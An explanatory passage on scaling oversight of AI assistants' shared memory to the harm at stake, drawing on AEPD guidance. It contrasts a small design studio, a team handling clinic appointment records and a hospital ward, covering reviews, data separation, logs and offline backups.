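The right amount of oversight depends on how much harm a bad entry could do, and group size is a poor guide to that. AEPD points out that the same AI system can have both high-risk and low-risk uses. It also advises choosing safeguards based on evidence that they work, because adding many of them for show is "security theatre".

A five-person design studio could manage with a page of rules and half an hour a month. It doesn't need a committee or an outside assessor. One member would read the new shared entries, check those about to expire, and export a copy. Another would handle any entry about the first, so that nobody rules on complaints about themselves. The studio should choose a product that lets it see, correct and export entries, and find out how long the vendor keeps deleted ones.

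Ana's team is even smaller but needs stricter rules, because Chen handles the clinics' appointment records. These can reveal that a particular person is having treatment, and the GDPR gives health data extra protection. The simplest safeguard is to keep patients' details out of the assistant's memory and have Chen check regularly that it hasn't stored any.

A hospital whose assistant helps with patient care can't keep patients' health details out of the assistant's memory, but it can separate them. AEPD describes a memory divided by purpose, by case and by user. A nurse's assistant then couldn't see what a colleague in billing had told theirs about the same patient. If an entry mentions a penicillin allergy, it should link to the patient's medical record, and the doctor should rely on the record.

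The hospital also needs a log of who read what, a data-protection officer, and somebody on every shift who can withdraw a dangerous entry at once, because a monthly review would be too slow. AEPD suggests that two people check decisions that greatly affect people, which would suit a shared rule about doses better than a note about where the spare monitors are. Central storage fits these needs because staff change several times a day and an auditor must be able to reconstruct what each of them saw. The hospital would still need a way for staff to report their own mistakes without every report going to the managers who assess them.

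The studio and the ward differ most clearly during an outage. The studio can usually wait for the service to come back, while a ward needs the information on paper or on a computer that works offline, and staff who have practised using that backup.
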